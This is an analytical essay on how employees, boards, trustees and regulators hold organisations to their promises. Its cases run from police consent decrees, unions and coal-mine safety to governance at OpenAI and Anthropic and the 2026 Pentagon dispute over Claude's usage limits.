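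Continued checking seems to help. Research summarised by LSE (2020) found that federal agreements reduced deaths at the hands of police only where a court had appointed a monitor. Cities where courts appoint monitors may differ in other ways, so the monitors may not explain the whole reduction. Walker's review of the federal programme found generally favourable evaluations of individual forces, with backsliding in some, but no comprehensive study of the programme.

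An overseer may abandon a reform agreement before the police do. In February 2026 the Justice Department joined Cleveland in asking a judge to end the city's police consent decree before the monitor had said the work was complete (*DOJ Joins Cleveland in Seeking End to Police Consent Decree*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). After federal support disappeared, Louisville and Minneapolis adopted local versions of their agreements, with independent monitors, though ProPublica describes progress in Louisville as slow. These two cities are an unusual test because their leaders are choosing to keep a promise that the original overseer no longer wants to enforce.

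### How leaders earn toleration

Holden asked his members to accept a deal after what he called ten years of sacrifices. Leaders who have recently delivered large gains can ask more of their members. In their book *In the Interest of Others*, John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi use this idea to explain why some unions support political causes that don't raise their members' pay.

As OnLabor summarises the theory, a union leader first wins the raises and benefits that members joined for. She can then present support for her favoured cause as one of the conditions of keeping her as leader. Ahlquist and Levi call this support a "leadership rent". Members give "contingent consent", meaning they go along with her as long as they keep getting what the union promised them.

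This rent depends on how much better the leader is than her rivals. Suppose she wins each member $3,000 a year more than any rival could. Members who cared only about money would accept political strikes that cost them up to $3,000 a year each, or ten days' pay at $300 a day. If a rival could match her contracts, they would not accept any political strike that cost them pay.

The leader also has to remain accountable. Ahlquist and Levi stress limits on her pay, members' power to remove her, and enough information for members to judge the causes she proposes. Without these, members couldn't tell whether she was using their goodwill for a cause or for herself.

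Over time, members may come to share the cause. A retired Australian dockworker told Ahlquist and Levi that he had known nothing about Indonesia's rebellion against the Dutch until he heard at a lunchtime union meeting that Dutch ships were coming to Sydney to load arms. He was not particularly political and did not sympathise with some union leaders' communism, but he joined the embargo against the ships.

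Selection could produce much of the same pattern. People who dislike political strikes may avoid activist unions, and leaders may choose causes that their members would have supported anyway. Dockworkers can also stop a country's trade, which helps them win high pay and makes their political strikes effective, so high pay and activism could occur together without one causing the other. The dockworker's story is evidence that members can change their minds, but it is one man's memory of events many years earlier.

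A chief executive who has made her staff rich has similar freedom. Staff who would otherwise object might let her delay a profitable product to keep a promise to a regulator, or break that promise so the product ships sooner.

### Unions and pay in supplier factories

Many multinational companies require their suppliers to adopt a code of conduct on working conditions. The multinational is the outside overseer, and a factory can easily decouple by signing the code and changing nothing. Bird, Short and Toffel (2019), in *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, used audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries to find out when suppliers' practices move closer to the code.

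Factories were more likely to bring their practices into line if they had a union or if an outside body had certified their management systems, and less likely if they paid workers by the piece. Factories with both a union and certification improved faster than those with only one, and either could offset the effect of piece-rate pay.

Piece rates create an internal constituency against the code, even among the workers it protects. A worker paid per shirt earns less when a shift ends on time or a machine stops for a safety check, and her supervisor may miss a production target. A union can bargain over that lost income and object when managers ignore the code. A technology company that promises outsiders careful testing but pays its staff bonuses for early launches creates a similar conflict.

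Selection is a serious concern, since nobody assigned unions or piece rates to factories at random. Owners who tolerate a union or pay for certification may already care more about working conditions. Bird and colleagues looked at whether practices moved towards the code, so their results are less likely to reflect only factories that were always better. But an owner who had just decided to improve might seek certification as part of the same effort. Causation could also run the other way, because workers may find it easier to organise once a factory has started to respect its code.

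The audits probably make unionised factories look worse than they are, because workers backed by a union should be more willing to tell an auditor about violations. The true difference between factories with and without unions could therefore be larger than the audits show.

### Safety committees in coal mines

At some American coal mines, a union helps to enforce federal safety rules. Under the United Mine Workers' system, a health and safety committee at each mine carries out its own inspections, accompanies government inspectors and follows the company's appeals against penalties. In extreme cases it can close a dangerous section of the mine, a power the union won in a contract with the operators. The committee's role is close to the one Ayres and Braithwaite propose for third parties, except that the committee works inside the mine and knows conditions there directly.

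Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, allowing for differences such as size, location and extraction method. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths (95% confidence intervals). The wide range for deaths makes the size of that effect quite uncertain. The differences were larger in big mines.

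Yet union mines reported more injuries overall. Morantz attributes this to differences in reporting. A mine can't easily hide a death or a crushed limb, but it can leave out a strained back, and non-union mines probably left out more of these minor injuries. A regulator who ranked mines by total reported injuries would have concluded that the union made them more dangerous. Similarly, a company whose staff report every minor breach of a safety policy may look worse than one whose staff keep quiet.

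Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found that union mines were no safer than non-union mines, or even had more accidents. Poor reporting explains some of this. Morantz also suggests that constant strikes in the 1970s limited what unions could do for safety, and that the union later got better at using federal procedures. If so, staff who support a rule also need to know how to work with the regulator, and they need managers who aren't in open conflict with them.

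Selection could account for some of the gap Morantz found, since unions may attract more cautious workers and better-run companies may have been more willing to accept a union. But miners have more reason to organise where the work is dangerous, which would probably shrink the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Stanford Law School, Morantz wrote that "taken at face value" her findings seem to support the idea that unions made mines substantially safer. Other researchers can't easily check this, because the government doesn't let her share the data on which mines had unions.

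### Stock options at companies that misreport

Unionised miners have good reason to want safety rules enforced because their lives are at risk, but employees whose company inflates its profits may gain from the deception if they hold its shares or options. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) investigates whether companies use options to keep their staff quiet. Such options would be a form of the side payment in Tirole's model.

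Researchers studied 784 shareholder actions over financial misreporting, involving 663 companies. According to the magazine CFO, the misreporting companies gave rank-and-file employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their total shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that hadn't misreported. They also gave staff more options while misreporting than in other years. Companies without an employee whistleblower had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% at those with one.

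These results fit the idea that stock options discourage staff from blowing the whistle, but they have other possible explanations. A fast-growing company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits. Comparing each company with itself in other years rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation, but not a growth spurt that coincided with the misreporting. Morale could also explain the link with whistleblowing, because staff at a company that grants few options may already be unhappy, which would make them more likely to report their managers.

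Another difficulty is that the sums seem small. Suppose a company worth $1 billion grants its 1,000 employees options over 2.44% of its shares, or about $24,000 of shares each. If exposure of the fraud cut the share price by 20%, the average employee would lose at most about $4,900 on these options. This seems too little to decide whether someone reports a crime, although the fear of losing a job might already have discouraged most people. The effect would be stronger if the company gave most of the options to the few employees who knew about the fraud, but a company-wide average doesn't show who received them.

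In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and argues that further research must rule out alternative explanations. Options made no overall difference in the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues, which adds to the doubt. However, the shareholder actions leave out any frauds that options kept hidden for good, so the real effect could be larger.

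Later research suggests that staff with options not only stay silent but also help to inflate profits. In *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western found that when ordinary employees received more options, companies did more to inflate short-term profits through their operations, for example by offering customers overly generous credit or producing more goods than they needed. They found no such link with changes to accounting judgements, as one would expect if the employees were responsible, because ordinary staff handle sales and production but rarely decide how to present the accounts.

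The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues can watch one another more easily. In the models, colleagues who watch one another usually help enforce a promise. When they all own options, they may instead pressure anyone who isn't helping to raise the share price.

This study has a selection problem too. A company that expects rapid growth may grant more options, relax its credit terms and build up inventory for honest reasons, and if growth then falls short, these choices would look much like manipulation. Executives' pay may also matter. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that accounting staff's incentives were more strongly linked to the quality of financial reports where senior executives had more to gain from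 misreporting.

Holderness and colleagues found a weaker link between options and inflated profits at companies whose boards had become more independent. An independent board may catch the manipulation, or discourage managers from asking for it. But companies choose their own directors, and a company that intends to mislead investors has little reason to appoint people who would stop it.

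## AI companies, their boards and their investors

An independent board can restrain people who profit from a rising share price, but only if it stays in place when they oppose it. In November 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an unusually independent board. Its directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business and, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement to keep commercial pressure from influencing decisions about powerful AI.

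### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to take him back, but the board appointed an interim chief executive instead. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research group.

On the Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Roughly 738 of the 770 employees (about 95%) eventually signed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and two of the outside directors who had removed him left the board.

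In Myerson's model, supporters can stop a leader from cheating them if they can act together. OpenAI's staff used that ability to stop an overseer from removing their leader.

Most of them had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. But the sale alone is unlikely to explain why 95% of staff signed. If half the staff stood to gain from it and all of them signed, 90% of the other half must have signed too. Money may also have influenced newer employees, who had equity they hoped to sell later.

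Microsoft's offer gave staff good outside jobs to go to, which made their threat to resign believable. In Gehlbach's model, such jobs strengthen members who have already organised. The offer doesn't explain why staff wanted Altman back, though. They had written only that they "may choose to" resign, and nobody knows how many would have gone.

The main reason hardly anyone took the board's side was probably its silence. In the experiments on broken threats, leaders who cited new information lost much less support. OpenAI's directors made a general accusation and gave staff no examples, so even employees who worried about Altman had nothing to weigh against the damage they could see. According to the letter, the directors had also told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a fair reading of a nonprofit's duties, but it was frightening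 for staff to hear from people who controlled their jobs.

Loyalty to Altman is harder to separate from these motives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss him but then signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. His signature was evidence that he wanted to save the company, but not that he had always trusted Altman. Social pressure must have mattered too, because colleagues could notice who had not signed a letter that already had hundreds of names.

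About 30 people did not sign. Some may have agreed with the board, while others may have been on leave or unwilling to sign anything in a crisis. The near-unanimity also hid disagreements that emerged later. In May 2024 two safety leaders quit, TIME reports, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others who left may have kept similar views to themselves, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time could put their equity at risk if they criticised the company.

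The case shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff would rather leave with him than stay. Microsoft and venture capitalists were pressing the board at the same time as the staff, so we can't tell whether the employees would have won alone.

### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because their job includes protecting charitable assets. The Delaware attorney general issued a statement of no objection that set out conditions, and the California attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

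Under these terms the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with others.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, not the company. It can review how the company develops and releases models, require extra safeguards, and stop a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

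A committee that can stop a release has real power in Selznick's sense, but it is less clear that it would use it. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect, so they would often be overseeing themselves. The foundation also held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, when the company was worth around $500 billion. A safety decision that cut that value by 10% would have cost the foundation about $13 billion.

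If the foundation fails to act, enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. California can go to court over an agreement that OpenAI signed. Delaware has a weaker position because it issued a statement of no objection, in which it decided not to challenge the restructuring on certain conditions. If OpenAI broke those conditions, Delaware's attorney general could presumably bring the challenge. Neither document gives employees an obvious way to sue, although they would often be the first to know that the company had misled the committee.

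The terms can also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The agreement also doesn't address what happened in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave. If they did so again because the committee had blocked a valuable release, the attorneys general could hold the company to its promise but couldn't make employees stay.

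### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was started by people who had left OpenAI, and in November 2023 its investors wanted to know whether they faced the same danger as OpenAI's. Anthropic's general counsel told them that the same thing couldn't happen there. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's outside overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had less power. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought a similar crisis was possible.

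Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Delaware law lets them manage it for a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that carries the right to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and three of five later, and would get advance notice of certain major decisions.

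Anthropic changed this arrangement a good deal before it listed on the Nasdaq in late 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing created five classes of stock, only one for sale to the public. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer who compared seven drafts found that the first contained no special share for the founders; Anthropic added one in a later draft.

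This Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares exist. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's.

The table sets out who decides what.

| Decision | Who has the power |
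|---|---|
| Three of seven board seats | The trust |
| Three more seats | Shareholders, with the founders' share casting 50.1% |
| The seventh seat | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Other general shareholder votes | The founders' share casts 50.1% |
| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders, plus a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights |

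Press accounts differ on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust chooses. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, reports that the trust elects four. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, says it fills three seats alone and needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove the seventh director. Both accounts can be right if the seventh director formally belongs to the trust's group but needs the committee's approval. The founders are likely to control the committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on it.

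The seventh seat matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. If each side's three directors voted together and the seventh seat were empty because they couldn't agree on a candidate, the trust's directors could block a plan that needed the board's approval, since a tied motion fails. But they couldn't dismiss the chief executive or order him to delay a model, and management could go ahead with any release it can approve by itself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in the same report, also doubts that the trustees could remove a majority of the board.

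The founders' extra votes have no expiry date, but they begin to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. Investors would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors they elect.

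The rule for dissolving the trust also seems to have changed. In June 2026, when Anthropic first filed confidentially, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could dissolve it. WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that by the time of the listing, dissolution required the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. This change prevents investors from removing the trust against the founders' wishes, but it also makes the trust more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to check.

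### Whether founders and employees could overrule the trustees

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told WVXU that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. He imagines a dispute over whether to release a very advanced model or delay it for a few months of extra tests.

Such an alliance may be able to find enough votes, but only just. After the listing, the seven founders each owned about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A shares, or about 22% together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. WVXU reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion and all of its equity can vote, that is another 23%. Founders and employees would then have roughly 45% of the ordinary votes and would need some outside investors to join them.

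This estimate could be too low or too high. Anthropic's strategic partners can hold Class N shares, which have no general voting rights. If those made up a fifth of the company, the employees' share of the remaining votes would rise to about 29% and the alliance would have a narrow majority. But unexercised options and unvested stock don't normally carry votes, and the $232 billion may include the founders' own stakes, each worth more than $20 billion. If it does, other employees would hold at most $92 billion, and the alliance would have only about 32% of the votes.

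If the founders' special share counts in this vote, its 50.1% is already a majority and the founders don't need the employees' votes. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the prospectus, also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests the employees have some separate say. That say may come from Class E, a class of stock for staff other than the co-founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says Class E carries votes on limited matters, and Business Standard's earlier *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) said that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

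Requiring all seven founders to agree is a bigger obstacle than the share count. Suppose each founder independently had an 80% chance of favouring dissolution. There would be a 97% chance that at least four agreed, which is enough to direct the Class F share, but only a 21% chance that all seven did. In practice the founders' views aren't independent, because they have worked together for years and two are siblings, so persuading most of them might come close to persuading all. If the rule counts only current members of Founder LLC, a founder who resigned in protest would also lose their veto, making dissolution easier for the others.

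Employees' shareholdings could also affect whether they support a safety delay. Divided evenly, $232 billion is about $44 million each, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee $4.4 million. If the total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else could still be as high as $17 million, and the loss $1.7 million. These sums are large enough to affect decisions, unlike the few thousand dollars in the earlier example of a misreporting company, but we can't tell from an average how much the safety researchers own.

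This wealth is also new. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, which then had just over 800 staff, offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each longer-serving employee at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Shares worth $2 million then would be worth more than $30 million at a valuation of $1 trillion, ignoring dilution. Most current staff joined after that offer. They chose a company that was already valuable, so they may care more about money than the early employees did, or they may have received fewer shares.

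Wealth can also make people braver. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, or about $4 million each using the higher average. Someone with that much money can afford to resign. Most of the remaining shares stay locked up for around 180 days, with some earlier releases, so it should be clear in 2027 whether disclosures about broken safety promises increase once staff can sell.

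Staff might take a safety concern to the trustees instead of siding with the founders, as Tallarita's scenario assumes they would. The trustees don't work at the company and have limited means of finding out what it is doing. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told WVXU that many employees joined because safety was "the guiding light". OpenAI's staff also included people worried about safety, but its board kept its reasons to itself and got almost no help from staff. To get more support, Anthropic's trustees would probably need to explain themselves early and in some detail.

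Such a fight is least likely to take the form of an open vote to dissolve the trust. Anthropic has promoted the trust for years as a check on itself, so abolishing it during a safety dispute would embarrass the founders in front of regulators, customers and some of their own staff. The founders could get much of the same result by withholding consent for a seventh director who sided with the trustees, and few people outside the company would notice.

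### The company's case

Anthropic says its founders and its trust are both there to resist investors. Its filing called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that the company's decisions might conflict with their financial interests. It said the company had already turned down business, for example by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and by choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

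The argument has some force. Shareholders who want a faster release can't outvote the founders, and because Anthropic disclosed the structure before anyone bought a public share, they can't easily claim it deceived them. As Gadinis expects, investors' questions should also make the company more transparent after the listing, which would help the trustees too.

The structure can't stop the share price from falling after a cautious decision. Tallarita expects investors to press the company when that happens. They have too few votes to win, but the fall also makes thousands of employees poorer, and the founders need those employees. Investors' views can therefore still reach the chief executive through his staff.

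Anthropic's founders have tried to reduce their conflict of interest by pledging 80% of their equity in the company to charity. A founder with $20 billion in equity would keep $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the founder $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for rushing a release. But a founder who believes the donations will do a great deal of good may care about the charities' loss as much as their own, and so still have a reason to want a high share price.

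At the opening bell Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. He made the commitment very publicly, so staff who joined for the mission could hold him to it. But he didn't say how much confidence would be enough or who would judge it, which makes a breach hard to prove.

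He also went further than the prospectus, at least as Mowshowitz reads it. On that reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down alone, because it thinks its other proposals for pacing AI development must apply to the whole industry. Employees who want a delay could then be told that the company's restraint had always depended on its competitors.

Anthropic's record so far contains little evidence about what happens when its trustees and founders disagree. Gadinis says agreement between the trust and the founders helped delay Mythos for several months, but adds that they felt they were leading the field at the time. In June 2026, less than three months after announcing the restrictions, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The trustees didn't have to overrule anyone, and employees didn't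 have to choose between the trustees and the founders.

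## AI companies and governments

Trustees and attorneys general can cite a charter or a signed agreement when they hold an AI company to a promise, but the White House obtained only voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on their limitations. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House created no way to monitor them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

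### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator for each company, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

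The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero. They averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The best result was 92% for helping people identify AI-generated images and audio, but it is inflated because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

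The table shows how widely individual indicators varied.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Its testing covers every risk the commitments name | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
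| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could guard its model weights carefully, say nothing for security reasons and score zero. A company could also get full marks for publishing an impressive policy that it then ignored. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

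The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions. They would have agreed on about half if each had said yes at random 53% of the time, so the vague wording of the commitments left much open to interpretation.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

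The scores are even less informative about the role of staff. The researchers left out leaks and press reports, so an employee who exposed a broken commitment would not have changed her company's score. One indicator does measure whether a company publicly identifies a trust and safety team and shows that the team has adequate resources or authority. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed it, perhaps because its safety staff had little power or because the company had not described the power they had. Under the indicator on insider threats, companies get credit for monitoring staff to prevent theft, and that monitoring could also catch an employee who copies evidence of a broken commitment.

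### Google and Project Maven

Governments are also customers, and may want a company to drop its own limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested after discovering that the company was quietly working on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. They objected to Google being in the business of war and feared that AI could help to kill people on the battlefield. Google then decided not to renew the contract, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) recounts. Defence officials criticised Google for failing to support national security while it continued to work in China. In June 2018 Google also published AI principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

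Project Maven is good evidence that staff can change a leader's decision. Google's leaders had taken the contract and kept quiet about it, so they presumably wanted it, but they decided to let it expire after employees objected. Bad publicity may have contributed, and letting a contract expire is easier than cancelling one. Still, Google probably would not have withdrawn when it did without the protest.

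The employees had in effect won a new pledge, since they had no earlier one to enforce. It lasted less than seven years, until Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. One possible reason is that organising takes effort, as in Gehlbach's model, and employees who have organised once may not be ready to do it again when the leader changes course years later. Many of the original protesters may also have left by then.

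### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI carries out deadly strikes without human involvement. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

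In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to carry out lethal strikes by itself, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

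On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

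The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally completed the designation on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

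The two sides didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In one case, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In the other, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the country's "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

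| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |
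| Practical effect | Agencies can't enforce the wider ban on Anthropic | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the law before them concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and didn't require a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

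On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Three reversals show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

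Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. But the government also wanted to use Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Lin noted that officials had also discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which she found hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

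### Letters from staff at Google and OpenAI

While Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and "continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

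By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, according to Axios. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories had given their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand.

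These numbers are small compared with the companies' workforces. By Engadget's count, the signatories made up about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent, and over 0.5% of OpenAI's workforce, which was estimated at fewer than 10,000. In 2023, by contrast, about 95% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Most people at Alphabet don't work on AI models, though, so 0.2% understates support among those who do. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models.

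A coalition of unions and worker groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published another letter, urging the companies to reject the Pentagon's demands and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. The second demand may have attracted employees who cared about immigration, but it also made the letter easier for leaders to dismiss as general opposition to the administration.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei described the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was accusing OpenAI of decoupling, but he runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business. Altman responded that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

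This outcome fits Arriola and colleagues' model, in which the prospect of a reward keeps opponents from uniting. The letter was meant to counter this by showing employees their counterparts' positions, much as Myerson's court lets captains learn how the ruler treats the others. But the employees could not commit their chief executives to anything.

### Whether staff changed any decision

Anthropic's leaders seem to have wanted the two limits regardless of pressure from staff. The limits were in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The open letters came from people at other companies, and Lin's account of the negotiations describes no protest or threat to resign by Anthropic's employees.

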